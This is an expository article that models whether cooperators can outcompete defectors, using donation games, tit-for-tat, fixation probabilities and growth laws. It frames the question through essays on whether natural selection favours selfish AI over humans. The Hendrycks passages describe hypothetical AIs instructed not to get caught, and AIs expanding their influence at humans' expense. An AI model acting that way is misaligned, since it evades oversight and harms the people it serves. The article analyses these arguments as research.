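# Modelling whether cooperative agents can outcompete selfish ones when the winner takes all

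## The claims and the basic tools for modelling them

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how types of behaviour spread or die out when the success of each depends on which others are around. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 to explain why animals often fight with restraint, and economists and AI researchers now use it too. One of its oldest problems is to explain prosocial agents, which benefit others at some loss to themselves. Such agents exist among both ants and humans, yet a rival that takes the benefits without the loss ought to do better. Their prospects look worse still in winner-take-all competition, where a small lead wins all or nearly all of the prize.

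Informal answers to the question run confidently in both directions, and two essays about AI show how far apart they can be.

### Two opposed claims

Ivan Vendrov's essay *Cooperators are more powerful than agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes a common assumption in AI safety that systems which plan and seek power will eventually beat everything else. Vendrov, who calls the argument very speculative, thinks it at least as plausible that cooperation decides who survives. The main evidence is biomass, the amount of matter that an organism directly controls. More than 99% of it belongs to bacteria, plants and fungi, which Vendrov sets aside as too small or too slow to control their matter as animals do. After roughly adjusting for size and speed, Vendrov finds two outliers, humans and social insects. Humans make up something like half of all large-animal biomass, and most of the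 rest is their livestock. Ants and termites are 2% of insect species but the majority of insect biomass. Termites cannot plan, but like humans, they coordinate with thousands or millions of their own species.

Vendrov adds that language models, which learn from human culture, had pulled ahead of AI systems that learn by trial and error. This claim is now dated, as Vendrov allowed it might become. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that by September 2026 OpenAI was running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem, though this is hardly evidence against cooperation, since the agents were all working on the same problem.

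A modeller will get more use from the list of conditions under which an environment should favour cooperators. Other powerful entities must exist, since otherwise there is nobody to cooperate with. They should meet repeatedly and be able to punish one another, and it should be easy to hurt a rival but hard to destroy it. It also helps if their values overlap, through genetic similarity or gains from trade, if they can communicate a great deal, and if they can commit themselves in advance, for instance by law or by showing one another their source code. Winner-take-all competition undermines the punishment condition, because a rival that has lost everything cannot retaliate in the next round.

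Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reaches the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. For the first premise, he relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many of them, derive new ones from old ones and copy the successful ones more. For the second premise, Hendrycks compares one company's AI, instructed never to break the law, with another company's AI, instructed not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it.

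Hendrycks knows that evolution has also produced cooperation, and goes through the usual explanations to argue that they will not protect humans. Returning favours pays only as long as humans have something to offer. Favouring kin would make AI systems favour one another. Competition between groups would reward groups made up purely of AIs, once humans no longer add anything. (On kin, Hendrycks states the biological rule backwards. Selection favours helping a relative when relatedness is *greater* than cost divided by benefit. The slip does no harm here, since the relatedness of humans to AI systems is negligible.)

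### Four words that leave the model open

Nobody can program either argument as it stands, because the words that carry the weight have several meanings and the meanings give different results.

*Cooperate* is the most ambiguous of these terms. Vendrov applies it to ants working with their nestmates, to language models learning from text and, in answer to a reader, to any attempt at a positive-sum interaction. But many positive-sum interactions reward both sides immediately, and in a model of those, cooperators win easily because nobody gains by holding back. The hard case is an agent that gives something up to help another with no guarantee of return. Hendrycks distinguishes altruism from cooperation, which may be mere self-interest, but for simplicity he calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs and not towards humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which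 restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps its developers build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor has behaved selfishly. A society of machines that helped one another loyally and shut humans out would therefore support both Vendrov's claim and Hendrycks's, so the two claims don't contradict each other until someone specifies who helps whom.

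Vendrov measures success by power, whereas Hendrycks treats power as a means to success, because influence and resources help an AI to spread. Vendrov also treats power-seeking and cooperation as mutually exclusive, which is doubtful even among animals. Chimpanzees, as Hendrycks points out, cooperate within the troop and attack other troops without mercy. The biomass record also doesn't establish what caused the dominance it measures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, start from nearly the same fact, that humans and their livestock account for more than 96% of mammalian biomass, but attribute it to intelligence, in particular collective intelligence. The termites support Vendrov's explanation, but two outliers are weak evidence for choosing between the explanations.

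The dispute over *select* continues. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced meek and obedient animals as well as fighting dogs, depending on what the breeders wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and sycophantic, the reverse of selfish. Hendrycks's answer to both is that firms choose under competitive pressure, so their choices follow what keeps them competitive, and that merely *appearing* useful also gets a product adopted.

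Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can test only outward behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, and that a deployed language model has no stake in its own replication. Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves in the wild would be dangerous. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction will be of little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. A modeller faces the same problem but has a simpler remedy, which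 is to write down the rule that decides which agents get copied. Docility can win if buyers copy whatever serves them, but it needs some other support if whatever gains resources makes more of itself.

Finally, *outcompete* can refer to different rivals. Vendrov compares whole species. Hendrycks mostly compares variants within a single population of AIs, but sometimes compares AIs with humans. The choice of rival matters because a type can lose to its neighbours in every population and still be most common in the populations that flourish, as a small game shows.

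### The donation game, payoff and fitness

In the donation game two agents meet, and each decides whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's gain depends on both decisions:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

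An agent gets one unit more by defecting, whatever its partner does: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Yet two cooperators get 2 each, while two defectors get nothing. Both facts together make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The word "cooperator" here describes only how an agent behaves, whatever it wants for its partner, so an agent that helps a partner it detests is still a cooperator. A model of preferences would also need a rule for how an agent's wishes determine its actions.

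The numbers in the table are payoffs, which are what an agent gains from its interactions. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent is copied or gains resources. Copying can mean having offspring, but it can also mean that others imitate a strategy, that a firm reinvests its profits, or that customers deploy more instances of an AI model. Modellers usually compute fitness from payoff. For example, *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* adds the same background amount R to both types' payoffs. If R is 10, an exploited cooperator has fitness 9 and the defector who exploited it has fitness 13. If R is 1,000, the figures are 999 and 1,003, and chance has much more influence on which agents are copied. How payoff translates into fitness is an assumption about the world, and the disagreement over breeders and ecosystems is largely about that assumption.

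### The replicator equation and the victory of defectors

Once fitness depends on how common each type is, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, observe, evolutionary game theory applies, whether the individuals are molecules, viruses or people. Its standard tool is the replicator equation, a rule by which a type's share of a very large population grows when its payoff is above average. Let x be the share of cooperators, P_C their average payoff and P_D that of defectors. The average over the whole population is then xP_C + (1 − x)P_D, and the share of cooperators changes at the rate

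dx/dt = x × (P_C − population average).

Putting in the average and collecting terms gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D),

which is the form that *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game* uses for an infinitely large, well-mixed population. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when either type is absent, so the equation never brings in a type that was not there at the start. The sign of P_C − P_D decides everything else.

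Suppose now that agents meet partners at random and never meet the same one again. Any agent, of either type, then has probability x of meeting a cooperator. The payoffs follow from the table:

P_C = 2x − 1(1 − x) = 3x − 1

P_D = 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x

P_C − P_D = −1

The difference is −c at every value of x, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero from any starting point between 0 and 1. A population that starts with 99% cooperators is down to 1% after about 9.2 units of time. Over the same period, the average payoff, 2x, drops from 1.98 to 0.02. Defectors' payoff also falls, from 2.97 to 0.03, but their share still grows because they always earn one unit more than cooperators, and payoffs affect the equation only through this difference.

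The result does not depend on the benefit b. Random meetings spread the cooperators' gifts evenly over everyone, so both types receive 3x and the gifts cancel. Raising b from 3 to 300 would make the population far richer but would not save the cooperators. Many informal arguments for cooperation go wrong here, by showing that cooperation is very productive and inferring that cooperators will prevail. Lo and Zhao find the same cancellation in a far more elaborate model of humans and AI. If AI systems that help humans make humanity larger or more capable, every AI lineage can draw on the improvement, including those that contributed nothing. They conclude that such shared benefits cannot by themselves favour the helpers.

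A finite population makes matters slightly worse for cooperators, because they can't receive their own help. With k cooperators present, a defector can receive from all k, but a cooperator only from the other k − 1. If everyone meets everyone else equally often in a population of N, the cooperator's handicap grows from c to c + b/(N − 1), which is 1.33 among ten agents and 1.03 among a hundred.

The game also shows why a claim that cooperators outcompete others must specify the rival. In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7. In a separate population with 10% cooperators, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors 0.3. Cooperators earn one unit less than defectors within each population, but a cooperator in the first earns more than a defector in the second, and the first population's average payoff is nine times as high. Biomass figures for whole species resemble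 the comparison between populations, whereas the replicator equation and Hendrycks's argument about variants of AI concern the comparison within one. Evidence from comparisons between populations can refute a claim about competition within one only if populations compete as units, and do so fast enough to outpace the spread of defectors within them.

### Algebra and simulation

The result above takes a few lines to derive and holds for every starting share and every positive b and c, but it assumes an infinite population, perfect mixing and no chance events. An agent-based model, which simulates individual agents and their interactions, does not need these assumptions. The program gives each agent a strategy and perhaps a memory, a stock of resources and a position in a network. It pairs agents off, adds up their payoffs, replaces some agents with copies of the more successful ones, and repeats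 this for many generations. It then repeats the whole run many times with different random numbers. Under the baseline assumptions, simulation and algebra agree. In an interview for Nautilus, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov describes simulations with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 20 for the cheat and −10 for the cooperator when only one side cheats. This is the donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, and everyone defects within about 500 generations.

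Simulation is most useful where formulas become unmanageable. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) pitted 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some with long memories, against each other in pairs in a finite population. For each of the 13,366 pairs, too many to work through by hand, they obtained the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single newcomer's type eventually takes over.

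A simulation can produce a result without showing why it happens. Morozov's collaborator Alexander Feigel had been evolving small populations of neural networks that always became cooperative, and he did not know why. The two then looked for the simplest model that would do the same, and arrived at one in which agents' willingness to cooperate depends on whom they are facing. Morozov presents this as cooperation without any special mechanism. It seems fairer to call recognition the mechanism, because agents who can tell partners apart can avoid giving to defectors, and b then no longer cancels when the payoffs of cooperators and defectors are compared.

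### The modeller's decisions in order

Anyone who claims that cooperators succeed is rejecting the baseline, and so has to say which of its assumptions fails. The decisions that settle this are best made in a fixed order, starting with what counts as winning. A rising share, a larger total and outright takeover are different outcomes, and a modeller who chooses among them after seeing the output can nearly always find one by which their favoured side won.

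In the baseline, defectors have a one-unit advantage whether they make up 1% or 99% of the population, so being ahead gives them nothing extra. A winner-take-all model needs a rule that makes a lead grow, and the rule should apply whether cooperators or defectors are ahead.

The modeller then decides which agents exist. The simplest models have only unconditional cooperators and defectors, but agents may also remember, recognise, punish or differ in patience. Paul Christiano's argument for altruists and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on the subject both depend on differences in patience. A separate choice, who meets whom, replaces the single probability x with two, one for each type, and any gap between them lets cooperators as a group keep more of what they give.

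The mechanism that helps cooperators should be added last, after the model has been run without it and shown defectors winning. In Lo and Zhao's proposal, for example, AI systems of one lineage share weights and infrastructure and can all fail together. If humans then preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, helping humans works as insurance. This requires humans to identify the right systems, and the lineage must still need their help. The donation game shows roughly how accurate the identification must be. Suppose an outside party tries to give a reward of 2 to cooperators only, and judges each agent correctly with probability q. Cooperators then gain 2q on average and defectors gain 2(1 − q), so the cooperators' payoff minus the defectors' changes from −1 to 4q − 3. Cooperators spread if q is above three quarters. If q is between one half and three quarters, the reward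 only slows their decline, and if q is below one half, it speeds the decline up.

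## Deciding what "outcompete" means

In the one-shot donation game, defectors earn one unit more than cooperators at every share, so they win under nearly every definition of competitive success. Different definitions can give different winners once agents can respond to one another. Suppose each pair plays the donation game five times in a row, still with b = 3 and c = 1. One type always defects. The other, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move, a strategy best known from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat agents help each other in all five rounds and earn 10 each. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and then stops giving, while the defector gains 3.

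| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 10 | −1 |
| Always-defect earns | 3 | 0 |

Does tit-for-tat outcompete always-defect? With these four numbers fixed, the answer can still be yes or no.

### Spreading, resisting and the ground between

Let x be tit-for-tat's share of a very large population in which partners meet at random. A tit-for-tat agent earns 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x, so tit-for-tat's advantage is 8x − 1. Near x = 0 the advantage is about −1, because tit-for-tat agents meet almost only defectors and lose 1 each time. Tit-for-tat therefore dies out when rare. At x = 1/8 the two types earn the same, and from any higher share tit-for-tat grows to 100% under the replicator equation.

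Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that a few newcomers cannot displace once nearly everyone plays it. It must earn more against itself than a newcomer earns against it or, if those payoffs are equal, earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Tit-for-tat meets this test because it earns 10 against itself, while always-defect earns 3 against it. Always-defect also meets it, because it earns 0 against itself and tit-for-tat earns −1 against it. In this game, then, stability means only that whichever type is established will be hard to dislodge.

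Stability also depends on which newcomers the modeller allows. An agent that always cooperates earns 10 against tit-for-tat, the same as tit-for-tat earns against itself, so selection doesn't prevent it from spreading by chance. If agents sometimes make mistakes, it has an advantage. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliations, which unconditional cooperators avoid. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can exploit them.

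A type's basin of attraction is the range of starting shares from which it wins. Tit-for-tat's basin covers seven eighths of the range, which makes it risk-dominant, meaning that it has the larger basin. The term comes from considering a player who doesn't know what the other will do and treats both possibilities as equally likely. Tit-for-tat then earns (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 on average, and always-defect earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Risk dominance is a good guide if the starting share could be anything. But a new type usually starts with one agent, so anyone who argues from a large basin also needs to explain how the type grew past a one-eighth share.

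### Takeover by a single agent

A single tit-for-tat agent cannot take over an infinite population. In a population of 100 it might, if chance raises the number of tit-for-tat agents to 14, because payoffs then favour them. The threshold is 13.75 agents rather than 12.5 because agents do not play against themselves. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's copies eventually fill the population. Without payoff differences, it is 1/N in a population of N agents, since every agent has the same chance of being the one whose copies take over. A fixation probability above 1/N means that selection helps the newcomer.

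Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculate this probability for the Moran process, a standard model of birth and death in a population of constant size. At each step one agent reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a random agent. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection strength. At w = 0 payoffs have no influence, and a larger w gives them more. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the fitness of the newcomer's type when it has one member, two members and so on, and g₁, g₂ and so on the fitness of the resident type at the same points. Then

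fixation probability = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) + … ),

where the last term multiplies all N − 1 ratios together. Each ratio compares the chance that the newcomer's type loses a member at that point with the chance that it gains one. When every ratio is 1, the denominator adds up to N and the probability is 1/N. For tit-for-tat among ten agents with w = 0.1, the ratios start at 1.17 and 1.05, then drop below 1 once there are three tit-for-tat agents. The formula gives 12.2%, compared with a neutral 10%.

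Selection therefore favours the replacement of defectors by tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat declines on average when it is rare. This is possible because the fixation probability depends on the whole route from one agent to N, and selection favours tit-for-tat along most of it. A takeover is still unlikely, since nearly 88% of these lone tit-for-tat agents leave no lasting descendants.

Nowak and colleagues also found a rule for when this happens, now known as the one-third law. When each type does best against its own kind, the population is large and selection is weak, a newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the population share it needs to break even is below one third. Tit-for-tat needs one eighth, so it meets this condition. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) gives an equivalent condition, that the newcomer's type must have above-average fitness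 when it makes up a third of the population. At that share, tit-for-tat earns 2.67 and always-defect earns 1. The law needs a correction in small populations, because helping a partner means helping one of only a few competitors. For the five-round game, the exact weak-selection condition is 5N > 22, so tit-for-tat needs a population of at least five.

Nowak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of stability for finite populations. Selection must oppose a lone newcomer at the start and keep its fixation probability below 1/N. Under weak selection in a population of five or more, tit-for-tat meets both requirements and always-defect meets only the first.

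### How selection strength changes the verdict

All of this assumed weak selection. To see what happens when selection is stronger, it is convenient to switch from birth and death to imitation. Under the Fermi rule, a random agent compares its payoff with that of another random agent and copies the other's type with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff))).

Here β is the selection strength. At β = 0 agents copy on a coin toss, and when β is very large they always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. The fixation formula keeps its form, except that e^(−β × (newcomer's payoff − resident's payoff)) takes the place of each ratio g/f. For one tit-for-tat agent among 99 defectors, with a neutral benchmark of 1%, it gives these results:

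| β | Chance of copying an agent who earns 1 more | Chance that the tit-for-tat agent takes over | How many times likelier this is than one defector taking over from tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 1.6% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.0% | about 4 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.009% | about 10¹²⁶ |

A lone tit-for-tat agent passes the 1/N test only when β is below about 0.25. To take over, it needs others to copy it against their own interest until there are 14 of its kind, and strong selection makes such a run of mistakes very rare. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) gives the general result that, under strong selection, the stability criterion for finite populations becomes equivalent to the one for infinite populations. A larger population has a similar effect. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 agents, the tit-for-tat agent takes over with probability 0.002%, far below the neutral 0.1%.

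No value of β is neutral. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses β = 1, in line with behavioural experiments on people, and at that value tit-for-tat fails. But β multiplies payoffs, so its value is meaningful only if the modeller states their units. The payoffs above are totals over five rounds. If agents compare their average payoff per round, every difference shrinks to a fifth, and β = 1 has the effect of β = 0.2. The probability then rises to 1.3% and tit-for-tat passes, although the agents and the game are unchanged. Modellers should therefore report the range of β over which a fixation result holds.

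The one-third law has other limits. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that it holds under weak selection for any imitation rule that responds in proportion to very small payoff differences, but generally fails for a rule that responds to the cube of the difference. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) describes conversions of payoff into fitness that reverse the law. Simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that it can break down when the population grows, so it may not hold in models of an expanding market.

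### Being most common in the long run

Using a fixation probability means treating takeover as final. If agents occasionally switch type at random, which modellers call mutation even when no genes are involved, the defeated type keeps coming back, and one can instead compare how common the types are on average over a very long time. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, prove that under the Fermi rule a single condition determines which of two types is more common, at any selection strength and any mutation rate, provided that mutation is equally likely in both directions. In a large population, this condition is risk dominance. For the five-round game it is 6N > 20, so tit-for-tat is more common in any population of four or more.

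At β = 1 with 100 agents, tit-for-tat fails the 1/N test badly but is still overwhelmingly the more common type in the long run. This is because about one in 10,600 lone tit-for-tat mutants displaces the defectors, while a lone defector practically never displaces tit-for-tat. If one tit-for-tat mutant appears in every thousand updates, a population of defectors will last for more than ten million updates on average, or about 100,000 per agent. Antal and colleagues caution that under strong selection a system can take a very long time to show its long-run average. In a contest between firms or AI systems, only the first hundred updates per agent may matter. The long-run test also assumes that a defeated type can reappear, which a winner may be able to prevent.

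*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) rigorously justifies the usual shortcut for finding long-run averages with more than two types. If mutation is rare enough, each mutant's type either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives, so the population nearly always consists of a single type. The modeller then needs only the rate of moving from each single-type population to every other, which is the mutation probability multiplied by the fixation probability. For two types with equal mutation rates, the time spent in each state is proportional to that type's fixation probability. At β = 0.01, tit-for-tat's fixation probability is 18 times always-defect's, so the population consists of tit-for-tat players about 95% of the time.

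According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012), a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N), or about 0.2% for 100 agents, is low enough for the shortcut to work in most games. In games where each type does best when the other is common, the two types can coexist for a very long time, so the rate must be below e^(−N)/√N. For 100 agents this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which makes the shortcut useless in practice for these games. It also fits people poorly, because they try new strategies fairly often.

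Mutation rates can determine which type wins. In an example with three types and ten agents, Fudenberg and Imhof find that one type holds the population only 6% of the time when all mutations are equally likely, but 87% of the time when its members mutate a hundred times less often than the others. In the five-round game, always-defect becomes the more common type at β = 0.01 if tit-for-tat agents turn into defectors more than 18 times as often as defectors turn into tit-for-tat agents. Such a difference is plausible, because only tit-for-tat needs a memory. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two classic results with different but reasonable assumptions about which mutations can occur, and found less cooperation in both cases.

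Adding a type can also change the ranking of those already present. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, give formulas for any number of types under weak selection in a large population. By these formulas, tit-for-tat still ranks first when unconditional cooperators join the five-round game. In a three-round game, tit-for-tat beats always-defect when they are the only two types, but always-defect comes out ahead once there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. The ranking can also change as selection grows stronger. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, generated three-type games at random and found that this happened at least once in about a quarter of them.

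### Choosing between the Moran process and the Fermi rule

The Fermi rule and the Moran process usually agree under weak selection, but in small populations under stronger selection, the choice between them can change which type is more common in the long run. With five agents playing the five-round game, tit-for-tat is more common under the Fermi rule at every β above zero. Under the Moran process with w = 0.4, a lone defector is 1.34 times as likely to take over as a lone tit-for-tat agent, so with rare mutation the population consists of defectors 57% of the time.

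The reversal comes from how each rule uses payoffs. A single tit-for-tat agent among four defectors has a payoff of −1 and a fitness of 0.2, while each defector has a fitness of 0.9. The Moran process uses the ratio of these fitnesses, 4.5, which puts tit-for-tat at a severe disadvantage. The Fermi rule uses the difference in payoff, 1.75, which tit-for-tat makes up for with larger differences in its favour later on.

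The Moran process suits cases in which agents reproduce or expand in proportion to what they have and places are limited. The Fermi rule suits agents that copy one another's strategies, such as firms that adopt a competitor's policy. The replicator equation is enough when the population is so large that chance hardly matters and no type starts with only a handful of members. When it is unclear which of two rules fits, it is best to run both.

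### Whether total welfare rises

None of these tests measures whether anyone ends up better off. When defectors win the one-shot game, the average payoff falls almost to zero, whereas a takeover by tit-for-tat in the five-round game raises the payoff per match from 0 to 10. Welfare, meaning the population's total payoff, rises and falls with cooperation in both games because each act of help adds 2 units and nothing else reduces payoffs. More cooperation may not increase welfare when the mechanism that sustains it substantially reduces payoffs.

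*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares punishment with reward in a population of 50 that plays a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Some cooperators also give up 1 to punish each defector they meet, or to reward each cooperator. Punishment usually produces more cooperation, but reward produces higher welfare in most cases, and stronger punishment tends to lower welfare. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1, for a combined payoff of +1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 3, the combined payoff falls to −3. Giving up 1 to provide a reward of 3 instead adds 2 to the total. The result is therefore partly built into the assumptions, because a reward worth more than the giver gives up is a second donation game.

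Comparing cooperation with welfare is more informative when an outside institution pays for the incentives. Han and colleagues subtract the institution's spending from the population's payoff, because otherwise any reward would look free. Reward and punishment of equal efficiency produce the same level of cooperation, but reward keeps welfare positive over a much wider range of conditions. Maximum cooperation is not always best, since welfare peaks when only about half the population cooperates if the institution must spend 1 to deliver a reward worth 0.7. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) observes that models of outside intervention still largely overlook welfare. The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the AI race model that Han (2023) summarises in *Evolutionary game theory*, safe conduct can be best for everyone collectively and still lose.

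### A template for a testable claim

We can model a claim that one type outcompetes another once we have specified five things. The right-hand column lists them for the five-round game.

| To specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Types | Tit-for-tat and always-defect, with no others and no mistakes |
| Starting shares | One tit-for-tat agent and 99 defectors |
| Competition rule | Everyone plays everyone; agents copy by the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, applied to total payoffs |
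| Time span | Until one type has taken over, with no further mutation |
| Test | Tit-for-tat takes over in more than 1% of runs |

The claim in the table is true because the probability is 2.0%. If β is 1, the claim is false by the same test, but true if the test is which type is more common in the long run with rare mutation.

The essays by Hendrycks and Vendrov look less opposed in this form. Hendrycks's AI, which is told not to get caught, starts as one product among many law-abiding ones, so he is claiming that a selfish type spreads when rare, over the few years in which developers copy one another. Vendrov's termites are evidence about which kinds of animal are most abundant after millions of years. Both essays could be right, because in the same game and at the same β, always-defect holds out against a lone tit-for-tat agent in the short run, but tit-for-tat is more common in the long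 run.

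## Representing winner-take-all competition

In the five-round game, once tit-for-tat had passed one eighth of the population, its advantage grew with its share, which increased its share further. This feedback came from that game's particular payoffs. People who call a market or an AI race winner-take-all usually mean more broadly that being bigger or slightly ahead is an advantage whatever game the agents are playing. Modellers can represent this advantage in several ways, and the choice largely determines how much better a cooperative latecomer must be to beat a selfish leader.

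### Growth laws

Let x be the size of a competitor, such as a population, a firm's capital or a country's output, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = k x^p.

Here k is the competitor's speed, and the exponent p sets how growth depends on size. Dividing by x gives the growth per unit of size, k x^(p−1). At p = 1 this is k, so each competitor grows at a constant percentage rate, and the one with the highest k ends up with nearly everything, however small it was at the start. Below p = 1, growth per unit falls as a competitor gets bigger, which protects small competitors. Above p = 1, growth per unit rises with size, and an early leader can win even against a faster type. Karev and Koonin trace the equation to work by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith on the first self-copying molecules (*Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, 2013).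 Biologists call the three cases survival of everybody (p below 1), of the fittest (p = 1) and of the common (p above 1).

When p = 2, a competitor with starting size x₀ grows according to dx/dt = kx², which has the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − k x₀ t). Suppose two competitors have the same k and start at 0.6 and 0.4. At time 1.6/k, the leader has reached 0.6/(1 − 0.96) = 15 and the follower 0.4/(1 − 0.64) = 1.11, so the leader's share has risen from 60% to 93%. To overtake, the follower must grow faster per unit of size, which requires a k more than 1.5 times the leader's. In general, for p above 1, the follower's k must exceed the leader's by a factor of more than (leader's size ÷ follower's size)^(p−1). If the leader has 90% and the follower 10%, that factor is 9 at p = 2.

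The value of k can be based on payoffs in the donation game. In a simple example, cooperators and defectors form two groups that never mix, and each group's k is its members' payoff plus a background amount of 10. Cooperators receive a payoff of 2 and defectors receive 0, so the cooperators' k is 12, which is 20% higher than the defectors' k of 10. The defectors start with 60% of the total.

| p | Defectors' share at time 1.6/k, equal k | Defectors' long-run share, equal k | Defectors' long-run share, cooperators' k 20% higher |
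|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

At p = 2, the more productive group loses. It would win if it started with more than about 45%. It would also win if the background payoff were below 4, because its k would then be more than 1.5 times the defectors'.

At p = 2, the leader's size becomes infinite at time 1.67/k, which is impossible for anything real. If the total is fixed instead, the shares follow the same path more slowly. The leader reaches 93% at time 4.2/k and approaches 100% but never reaches it. Karev and Koonin prove the corresponding result for p below 1. With a fixed total, the p = 2 law is the replicator equation for types whose payoff is k times their own share. Either type is stable once established, and with equal k the boundary between their basins of attraction is at a share of one half.

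### Where the exponent comes from

Günter von Kiedrowski observed the case p = ½ in 1986 in short synthetic relatives of DNA that copy themselves without enzymes. A new copy sticks to its template, and neither strand can be copied again until they separate. As a molecule becomes more common, a larger share of it is stuck in pairs, and its growth is proportional to the square root of its amount. Szathmáry and Gladkih concluded in 1989 that competing molecules of this kind would all survive.

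Later work, much of it Szathmáry's own, has narrowed that conclusion. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, show that it depends on whether a type's growth is limited by its own numbers or by everyone's. If strands pair only with their own kind, rare types have an advantage, so the types coexist. The fastest copier wins if strands pair with every kind equally, because crowding then slows all types alike. The same distinction matters above p = 1, where it is easier to overlook. If growth per unit depends on the competitors' combined size rather than on each competitor's own, the total can grow explosively without the leader gaining any advantage from its size.

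The equation is also unreliable at small sizes. For p below 1, growth per unit becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so no type can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, call this an artefact. They model the pairing and separation of strands explicitly and find definite limits on how many types can coexist. They also add a molecule that grows exponentially because its free strands do not pair up. Any increase in the total the system can hold goes entirely to this molecule, even if it copies itself more slowly than the others. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, model finite populations, where chance also matters. Most types coexist when the population is large and copying speeds are similar, but a scarcer supply of building blocks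 can bring back survival of the fittest.

For p above 1, the law has the opposite fault. Growth per unit falls to zero as x does, so at p = 2 a newcomer with 1% needs a k more than 99 times the leader's to gain on a leader with the other 99%. Under this law incumbents are hard to displace by assumption, so it can't be used to test whether they are.

### Contests and decisiveness

Often competitors fight over a prize instead of growing side by side. Economists then use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, compare its place in the theory of conflict to that of the production function in the theory of production. In its most common form, the chance that side 1 wins is

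e₁^m / (e₁^m + e₂^m),

where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts and m is the decisiveness. A 60/40 split in effort gives the stronger side a 60% chance at m = 1, 69% at m = 2 and 88% at m = 5. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the larger effort always wins.

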